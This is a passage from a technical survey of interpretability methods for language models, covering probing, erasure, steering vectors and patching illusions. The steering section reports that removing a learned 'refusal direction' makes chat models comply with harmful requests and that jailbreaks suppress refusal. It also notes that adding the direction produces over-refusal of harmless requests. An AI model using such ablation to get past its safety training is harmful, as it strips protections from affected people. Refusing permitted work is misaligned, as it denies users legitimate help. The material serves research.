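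Gurnee and Tegmark saw a related problem with their place probes. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and no representation of latitude. A probe could add up the country directions, each weighted by that country's latitude, and put every city near the middle of its country. The probe would then have learned the map from the labels, not found it in the model. To check, they left one country at a time out of the training data. The probes did much worse on the missing country, though still better than chance. They tended to place it correctly relative to other places but get its absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself.

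In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found more support for the sceptical reading. Always guessing the average position of the correct country gives an R² of 0.96, so a high score requires little more than knowing the country. Within countries, the predictions from Llama-2-7B had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, the probes did worse than a constant guess.

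Barenholtz also ran the probes on fixed word vectors such as GloVe's, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. These probes reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 for location. Probes on vectors trained on Wikipedia, with one vector for each place, reached 0.79, against about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B on the same places. Llama-2 was more precise, with a typical error of 758 km against 2,448 km, even though the Wikipedia vectors had the advantage of already being matched to the right places. But much of what the probes decode is already available from the words that appear near the names in text. A decoded location doesn't show that the model has anything like a map, and a truth probe needs the same comparison with fixed word vectors.

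### Control tasks

A probe can also pass a held-out test by memorising words. This is a risk in part-of-speech tagging, because most words in the held-out sentences also appear in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much memorisation a probe can do:

1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 parts of speech, and use that tag wherever the word appears.
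2. Train the same kind of probe to predict the random tags, and test it on held-out sentences.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because it also learned the random tags well, its high accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity.

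The control-task method assumes that only the probe can learn the random tags assigned to words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this after a probing method that seemed selective on other tests reached 74% on a control task. A random tag depends only on the word, and a model's activations usually encode which word it is reading, so some of the control score may come from information in the activations rather than from the probe's learning.

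A control task also rules out only the shortcut that its random labels reproduce. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore uses controls designed for position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main results outperformed the second control, so they had learned more than position. However, even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is present.

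### Erasing a feature

To find out whether a model uses some information, one can remove it and see what breaks. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced an eraser called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, and let v be its direction.
2. Replace every activation h with h − (v·h)v, whose position along v is zero.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the commonest label.

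In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased a grammatical property from the last-layer activations of BERT, a Google model from 2018, and measured how much less accurately it then predicted words. Since any damage to the activations might lower accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

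| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Erasing part-of-speech information harmed word prediction far more than random removal did. The harm could still have come from losing something correlated with parts of speech, so Elazar and colleagues gave the correct broad tags back to the word predictor and retrained it. Accuracy recovered to 97%, which suggests that the missing information was the tags.

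Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe could find them easily, but BERT did no worse without them, so its word predictor apparently didn't use them. That conclusion applies only to one point in the network and one task. Earlier layers may already have used the boundaries, and when BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing them lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

INLP is also imprecise, since removing 585 directions takes out most of BERT's 768 dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection, based on the averages of the two classes, was enough to remove gender from word vectors. The projection worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

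*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that leaves no linear correlation between the activations and the label. For a yes-or-no property, the version in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) simplifies to

h′ = h − δ × [a·(h − μ)] / (a·δ), with a = Σ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the difference of means, μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. The eraser measures the property along a, which accounts for correlations between the entries, and subtracts it along δ.

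In the worked example with the four cities, δ = (3, 4), μ = (1.5, 2) and the vector a points along (1, 1). Paris, at (4, 3), and Chicago, at (1, −1), both move to (2.5, 1). Tokyo and Hanoi move to (0.5, 3). Each true statement now has the same activation as a false one, so no probe of any kind could tell them apart.

LEACE guarantees only that the two classes have the same average. A logistic regression trained on the erased data can do no better than a constant guess, but in real data other differences between the classes can survive. Suppose that nine out of ten true statements score 1 on some direction, the rest score −9, and every false statement scores 0. Both averages are 0, yet the AUROC is 0.9. INLP can also leave information behind. After Ravfogel and colleagues used it to erase gender from GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network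 still reached 85%. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so the model might still use information that no linear probe can find.

An eraser also removes everything that differs on average between the two classes, so one fitted to true and false statements could remove differences in phrasing or familiarity. If the model then does worse, this shows that it needed something the eraser removed. It doesn't show that changing "false" to "true" inside the model would make it answer as if the statement were true. Testing that requires changing the value instead of deleting it.

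## Steering a model along a direction

Steering makes this kind of change, and its best-known success is in controlling refusal. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and others computed the refusal direction mentioned earlier as a difference of means for each model they tested. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

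Either result alone would be ambiguous. Removing a direction might stop refusals by damaging something else they depend on, and adding a large vector might cause refusals through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Getting both results with the same direction is stronger evidence that the model uses it to refuse. Arditi and others described their direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal.

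Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes two findings. Wollschläger and others found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and others separated a direction for refusing from a direction for harmfulness. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, stopped the refusal while the model apparently still represented the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too often.

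### Contrast pairs and the Golden Gate Bridge

Rimsky and others applied a similar method to a range of behaviors, including sycophancy, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). For contrastive activation addition (CAA), each training example is a multiple-choice question with one answer that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on the question with each answer attached and averages the differences:

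v = average of [h(question + matching answer) − h(question + other answer)]

Both runs contain the same question, so subtracting their activations largely cancels the question's content, and averaging over hundreds of questions reduces the remaining noise. The researcher then adds λv to the activation at every token after the prompt. The vector v keeps its original length, so λ = 1 moves an activation by the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer.

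A sparse autoencoder can supply the direction instead, as it did for the Golden Gate Bridge feature described earlier, from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). According to Anthropic, the feature responds to discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it, so it detects more than particular words.

To turn a feature up, Templeton and colleagues set its strength to a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps, which amount to

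h′ = h + (α − z)d

where d is the feature's direction and z is its current strength. If α is 10 and the feature is already at 3, this adds 7 units. CAA adds the same amount whatever the starting point. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of CAA, because the same multiplier can produce different amounts of the behavior in different contexts.

### How often steering works

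Refusal and the Golden Gate Bridge are famous because steering worked so well on them. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA more widely, on 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question they measured

m = score of the matching answer − score of the other answer

where the scores are the ones the model turns into probabilities. They repeated this with values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. A positive slope means that steering pushes the model the intended way. Slopes varied widely between questions in the same dataset, and on several datasets almost half were negative.

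Part of this variation came from whether the matching answer was labeled (A) or (B), even though Tan and colleagues had made the two equally common, which should have kept the vector from favoring either. The models were easier to steer when the matching answer was (B) on a dataset about accepting changes to one's goals, and when it was (A) on one about self-awareness. Such biases explained much of the variation on some datasets and little on others. Vectors also tended to work less well when the researchers changed the prompt's instructions, though many still had an effect.

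Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause, using 36 datasets and Llama-2-7B. They built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, for instance with and without worked examples. Every kind raised m on average but lowered it on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the kind of prompt. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. Lowering m doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. Different kinds of prompt also gave different directions for the same behavior. Some pairs were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only 0.07, yet all seven kinds steered about equally well.

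Steering worked better when the differences from individual training questions pointed the same way. An average can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose we scale each of n differences to length one, and let c be the average cosine between two of them. Their mean v then satisfies

|v|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c

and the average cosine between v and a single difference is |v|. With 250 questions and c = 0.09, this comes to 0.31. The vector is then a poor guide to what separates the two answers on any particular question.

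In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun concludes that one direction is often too simple to approximate how a model represents a behavior. The shorter paper by Braun and colleagues leaves open a second explanation, that the training questions don't isolate the behavior well enough to reveal its direction. For a truth probe, better data would help with the second problem but not the first.

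### Steering against prompting

These tests measure only which of two answers a model prefers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, instead had two of Google's Gemma-2 models write full replies to ordinary instructions while they steered the models towards concepts from a list of 500. Another language model gave each reply a mark from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

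3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, even for a fluent reply that mentions the concept but ignores the instruction. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | not tested | 0.615 |
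| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include the concept was the best way to steer it. The difference of means beat the sparse autoencoder at both detecting concepts and steering. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but scored less than half as high on steering, which fits Marks and Tegmark's comparison of the two methods. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering.

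The high detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted the words in the text, with no access to the model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914.

Some of the autoencoders' poor steering may have come from bad labels. AxBench relied on feature descriptions written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features in the larger Gemma model by matching them to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". With labels from several of the site's forums, steering did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

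Jørgensen and Hansen only partly rebut Wu and colleagues, because the two studies steered towards different concepts. Wu and colleagues sampled theirs from a list of feature labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a tag. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. The rebuttal shows that some autoencoder features steer well, but a researcher who starts from a particular concept, such as truth, can't assume that the autoencoder has a good feature for it.

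### Predicting when steering will work

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether the logit lens can predict which concepts and layers respond to steering. The logit lens converts an activation from an earlier layer directly into scores for words, as if it came from the final layer. Billa recorded how often the right answer got the highest score at each layer. Across 24 concepts in five models, a concept's best result on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how far steering could raise the probability of a chosen word.

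Adding a vector v to an activation changes the word scores by roughly Uv, where U is the matrix that produces the scores, provided the later layers have little effect. Steering towards "Paris" should therefore work when Uv has a large entry for "Paris". In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13, in the middle of the network, where the logit lens never produced the right answer.

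Some of the correlation is trivial, because several concepts scored near zero on both measures. Without those concepts, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the models but at least 0.84 in three others.

A trained linear probe didn't help in choosing a layer to steer, because its accuracy was above 93% at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. The information was linearly decodable in those early layers, but the direction didn't yet point towards the output word.

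Billa tested only single-token answers. Broader behaviors may not need this alignment with particular words. For example, Tan and colleagues got their best results with Llama-2-7B at layer 13 of 32, whereas in Billa's models the right words usually emerged in about the last quarter of the layers.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, predict success from the training activations alone. They divide the squared distance between the two class averages by the spread within the classes:

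SNR = |μ(+) − μ(−)|² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

Across six models and 38 datasets, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) had a correlation of 0.76 with the slope that Tan and colleagues used to measure steering. Controlling for the dataset or the layer barely changed the correlation.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the ratio measures using artificial activations, which they made by mixing a known concept direction with random amounts of other features. The ratio correlated strongly with how close the difference of means was to the true direction (rank correlation 0.91), and hardly at all with how much the features' directions overlapped. This suggests that steering can fail because the training data give a poor estimate of a direction that does exist. But nobody knows the true direction in a real model, and they acknowledge that some other factor could produce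 both a high ratio and successful steering.

### Steering the answer without the reasoning

Steering that makes a model more accurate may not have improved its reasoning. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got nearly all the entailment questions right and every contradiction question wrong. When they applied a steering vector to the contradiction questions only, accuracy on those questions rose to 100%.

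They then applied the same vector to 500 entailment questions. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model gave 298 false answers of "contradiction". Two further checks pointed the same way:

- Raising the score of the label directly, without touching the activations, gave the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning tests.
- Steering only at the final answer token reproduced the whole improvement, while steering only during the model's written reasoning produced none of it.

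The vector had made the model more likely to write a particular word because of its training data. Yuan and Vlachos computed the vector by subtracting the average activation on questions the model got wrong from the average on those it got right. The model failed only on contradictions, so the data couldn't separate being correct from the label that the question called for. A truth vector could have the same flaw if every true statement in its training data called for the same answer.

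The effect of weaker steering is less clear. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradictions without harming entailment, but their table lists perfect accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1. The collapse is well supported only at 1.5, the strength they used in the main test.

### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

Researchers who steer models usually assume that if a direction points towards examples of a concept, adding it will promote the concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions that suppress the concept instead. They worked with attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. For each head, they computed a difference of means, checked how well it distinguished texts with and without the concept, and added multiples of it to the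 head's output.

Researchers tested truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and willingness to accept correction in three models. For all 15 pairs of concept and model, they found directions that detected the concept well but suppressed it when added and promoted it when subtracted. One direction in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favor those answers less.

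Tan and colleagues found that steering backfired on some individual questions, and Braun and colleagues found that this happened mostly with vectors that separated the two classes poorly. Torop and colleagues found vectors that separate the classes well but have, on average, the opposite of the intended effect. They searched for the three clearest cases for each combination of model and concept, so their examples don't show how common such vectors are.

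A second set of experiments suggests that heads that need steering with the opposite sign are common enough to matter. Inference-time intervention, a widely used method, picks the heads that best detect a concept and steers them all with the same sign. Torop and colleagues first checked how steering each head affected later heads that also detect the concept. If steering a head lowered the later heads' scores, they reversed the sign for that head. This improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. For truthfulness in Gemma 3 12B, the ordinary method left the score at 0.71, the same as without steering, while the corrected method raised it to 0.82.

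A small invented example shows how a good detector can push the wrong way. Suppose a model's preference for a behavior is

m = 2b − a

where a and b are the outputs of two heads, and both are 1 on texts that show the behavior and 0 on other texts. Each head detects the behavior perfectly, and m is higher on those texts, at 1 against 0. But adding 1 to a alone lowers m by 1, because a acts as a counterweight to b. Adding 1 to both heads raises m by 1. Torop and colleagues don't claim that their heads work this way, and the cause of the inversion remains unknown.

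Adding a small multiple αv to an activation changes m by about α(g·v), where g is the gradient of m, which gives its sensitivity to each entry of the activation. The difference of means δ depends only on how activations differ between the two classes. Adding a small positive multiple of δ has the intended effect if g·δ is positive, which a probe's accuracy doesn't guarantee.

The last layer is an exception. If we ignore the final rescaling of the activation, m is simply g·h there, so

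g·δ = average m on positive examples − average m on negative examples

If the model already favors the concept more on the positive examples, adding δ must strengthen that preference. In earlier layers, g varies from one input to the next, so the same vector can strengthen the preference on one question and weaken it on another. A single attention head contributes only part of the difference between the classes, and adding that part can have the opposite effect from adding the whole difference.

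The same direction can therefore work for both reading and steering, as it seems to for refusal, but researchers have to test this for each concept and each place in the model. Steering with a truth probe that has a high AUROC might have no effect, or might make the model less truthful. The probe might still read the activations correctly, since the inverted directions detected their concepts well. If one direction is needed for both reading and steering, it may help to train it for both. The direction that Wu and colleagues trained this way detected concepts about as well as the linear probe, and its steering score was more than five times as high.

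## Why a successful intervention can misidentify what the model uses

Many different vectors can produce the same change in a model's behavior, and some of them work through pathways that the model doesn't use when it runs normally. Successful steering therefore doesn't establish that the model represents the concept along the added direction, though researchers often conclude that it does. Their conclusion seems safer than one drawn from a probe because the intervention changed the model's behavior.

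### Many vectors with the same effect

The gradient formula from the discussion of steering extends to all the output scores at once. Adding αv changes them by about αJv, where each row of the matrix J, the Jacobian, is the gradient of one score. If the later layers ignore some vector n, so that Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

To this approximation, steering with v + n has exactly the same effect as steering with v, however long n is. For example, if the output depends only on an activation's first entry, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 5), even though the angle between them is 79 degrees. We can't tell from behavior alone which of them, if either, is the model's own direction for the concept, so statisticians would call the direction non-identifiable.

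Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument and test it on five traits, including truthfulness and formality, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They steered with a difference of means, then with the same vector plus a random one perpendicular to it, and scored the trait in the replies with classifiers. On average, the scores differed by about 0.12 standard deviations, which is negligible by the usual convention. Vectors from two extraction methods also gave similar scores. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart, yet their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

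Outputs with similar trait scores can still differ. In a separate test on truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the next-token scores by 113 units, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 118. With one set of prompts, the difference in truthfulness reached about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute that difference to higher variance in the classifier, but higher variance would normally make the measure smaller, since it divides by the spread.

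It is also unclear how many directions the later layers ignore. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that activations in Llama's middle layer varied appreciably along only 59 of 4,096 dimensions, but this doesn't show which directions the later layers ignore. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) checked one point in GPT-2 Small's residual stream and found no direction that every later component ignored. Exactly equivalent vectors may therefore be rare, but vectors that look equivalent on a coarse measure of behavior seem easy to find.

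### The subspace patching illusion

A direction along which activations never vary can still have a strong effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues showed how such a direction can make a patch succeed for the wrong reason. Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x. It stores x as the activation (x, 0, x), then computes

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first entry varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third passes the input to the output.

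The network's activation is (1, 0, 1) on an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) on an input of 5. We patch values from the second run into the first. Copying the first entry leaves the output at 1, and so does copying the second, which is zero in both runs. Next we patch along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the two. The activations' positions along v are 0.71 and 3.54, so the patch adds 2.83v, or (2, 2, 0). The new activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

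The patch has moved part of a difference from an entry that doesn't matter into one that the network never uses. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network carries its input along v.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave the milk to", it predicts "Mary", partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier work had traced this signal to certain attention heads and found that the feedforward part of layer 8 contributed little. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction there so that patching along it would make the model predict the wrong name. They trained another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names.

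| What they patched | Feedforward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its ignored component | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. The −8% means that patching the whole feedforward activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, whereas patching only the direction inside it removed almost half of that preference.

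The feedforward part computes 3,072 hidden values and multiplies them by a matrix that produces 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions, as in the copying network. The residual-stream direction needed no such help. (There, "ignored" means ignored by the three attention heads that copy the name.)

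Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feedforward weights with random numbers, so such a direction doesn't depend on what the layer has learned. They also trained patches that made GPT-2 XL answer factual prompts incorrectly, such as by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patches stopped working when they removed the ignored component. By the same reasoning, successfully editing a fact at one layer doesn't show that the model stores the fact there.

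### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the label "illusion". Some of them developed distributed alignment search (DAS), the training method that found these directions. They point out that in the copying network, the correct direction, (0, 0, 1), also fails the test of removing the ignored component. What remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

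However, the copying network is a poor test of this check. The remaining vector has length 0.45, which weakens the patch. Rescaled to length one, it gives the full output of 5, but so does the rescaled remainder of the illusory direction. Because the network has only one output number, both remainders point along (0, 2, 1), and the check can't distinguish them. It can distinguish them in GPT-2, whose feedforward part has 768 outputs.

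Wu and colleagues' objection about accuracy is stronger. Patching along the feedforward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They note that a patch can halve the model's preference for the right name without changing its answer, by moving that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components contribute to the answer, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes about half of the preference. Their patches for facts did change answers, but they trained each one on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues expect these directions to fail on any other pair.

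The feedforward part may instead contain two signals that normally cancel out and that the patch separates. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported case of this as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that it happens in every layer where one can find such a direction. Even if it does, the patch shows what the layer can do in an unusual state, and a claim about what a model believes needs evidence about how the model normally works.

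### Comparing a part with the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a general reason why a learned direction can have more effect than the whole activation. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, and let g be the gradient of the output measure, as in the discussion of steering. To first order, patching along a unit vector d changes the output by (g·d)(d·Δ). If d₁, d₂ and so on are perpendicular and together span the whole space, then

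(g·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + (g·d₂)(d₂·Δ) + … = g·Δ

The right-hand side is the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others, taken together, push the output back. The largest effect any single direction can have is

½(g·Δ + |g||Δ|)

In the copying network, g = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4). Patching the whole activation raises the output by 4, but patching only the single direction with the largest effect raises it by 8.3. Training that keeps rewarding larger effects will favor such a direction, whether or not it isolates the concept better.

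Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in six small models by patching different parts of sentences at different layers. DAS directions had significantly more effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places they tested. In one set of movie reviews, patching the whole activation at a verb moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's verdict 9% as far as switching the entire review did, while patching only the DAS direction moved it 86% as far. When they changed the training target to match the effect of the whole activation, most of this extra effect disappeared.

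They cite GPT-2's 46.7% and −8% as an example of the pattern. But the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than the whole activation, 140.7% compared with 123.6%, so a larger effect isn't proof of an illusion. The comparison measures how much of an effect the network itself produces and doesn't show whether the direction is the right one.

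Difference-of-means directions, which are not trained to produce a larger effect, mostly had effects close to that of the whole activation. Truth directions found this way are probably less prone to this problem, although Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patching, not steering.

### Aligning a network with an algorithm

Researchers also use patching to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose the network sees two pairs of symbols and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, then compares the result with the right pair. For A, A, B, C, the left pair matches and the right one doesn't, so the answer is "no". If we replace the result for the left pair with the one from D, E, F, F, where the left pair doesn't match, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "yes".

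An interchange intervention makes the same replacement inside the network by copying the part of the activation thought to store the left pair's result from one run to the other. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these replacements after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

To find the right part, researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. They swap some coordinates and convert the result back. In DAS, the map is a rotation, so the swap is a patch along one or more directions.

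Nothing in the basic idea requires the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the map, one can align any algorithm with any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
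- The network has room to carry out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions make the result less surprising. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can in effect work as a lookup table. It can determine what the algorithm would answer after a swap and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs.

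In experiments, Sutter and colleagues used flexible neural networks as maps and reached near-perfect accuracy on held-out examples of the task with the two names, even in Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, one such map was near-perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

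The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps can miss features that a model stores in other ways, such as the circles in which some models arrange weekdays and months, while a map flexible enough to find any feature may do the computation itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks exposed a similar problem with powerful probes, but interventions were supposed to be a stronger test than probing.

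### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English language model with a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behavior. Intervening on a direction halfway between the two to change the gender can turn "is" into "are". This result would wrongly suggest that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number.

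They call such a link a parasite feature. Unlike the copying network, the model normally uses the direction that controls its output, so a search for unused directions wouldn't expose the problem. The link also joins two different concepts. DAS with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations found parasite features in trained models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

Similarly, a model might have one direction that separates true statements from false ones and an unrelated direction that makes it write "TRUE". A learned patch could change the output by combining the two, even if the model never uses the first direction to produce its output.

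### Strong effects and stable ones

An intervention can also find a representation that the model does use, but that is specific to one kind of prompt. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads. Researchers choose the heads whose patched outputs most help a model continue a pattern such as "hot → cold, big → small".

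Opiełka and colleagues tested seven relations, including antonyms and translation, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, the same in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts. They then built concept vectors from the attention heads whose outputs were most similar for prompts about the same relation, whatever the format. In all four models, the top five heads for function vectors and the top five for concept vectors did not overlap, and the top 20 shared at most four.

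In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was about to translate "salty" after a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations. Steering with the antonym function vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The concept vectors from the open-ended and multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 and 35 points, respectively.

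Overall, concept vectors had weaker effects when the formats matched but more consistent effects when they differed. Choosing whichever component changes the output most could therefore cause a researcher to miss the more general representation. Reading a model's beliefs requires a representation that stays the same when someone rephrases the question.

### Making a causal claim stronger

Suppose patching along a learned direction changes a model's verdict on a statement from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend also patching the whole activation at the same place, both alone and together with another part of the sentence, because the model may spread information over several tokens. If patching the direction has an effect but patching the whole activation doesn't, the result isn't evidence that the model uses that place. They also recommend repeating the patch while holding the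 model's attention patterns fixed. In the movie reviews, this reduced the learned direction's effect at the verb from 86% to 9%, so most of the original effect had come from redirecting attention.

Makelov and colleagues advise searching in the residual stream and identifying which components write to the direction and which read from it. When they did this for their faithful direction in GPT-2, they found that the heads already known to carry the signal about name order wrote to it. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affected the name-copying heads. These findings are much better evidence than a changed answer, but getting them requires knowing a lot about how the model does the task.

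The test examples should also differ from the training examples in more than their subject matter. Makelov and colleagues changed the names, objects and sentence templates in their GPT-2 test. For truth, work on function vectors suggests changing the format too, for instance by training on true/false questions and testing on multiple choice.

The search method needs its own controls. Researchers can run it on a copy of the model with random weights, and they can use it to search for a link that the model shouldn't have, such as one from the subject's gender to the verb's number. If the method finds a link in either test, its success with truth is weak evidence that the model uses truth to reach its verdict.

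## Circles, curves and features that need several directions

A search for one direction can also fail because the feature needs several. The standard example against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is the weekday circle, on which the activations for Monday to Sunday lie in calendar order. Work from 2026 has made this example look weaker. Better evidence comes from how models add numbers and from some small recurrent networks.

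### What makes a feature irreducible

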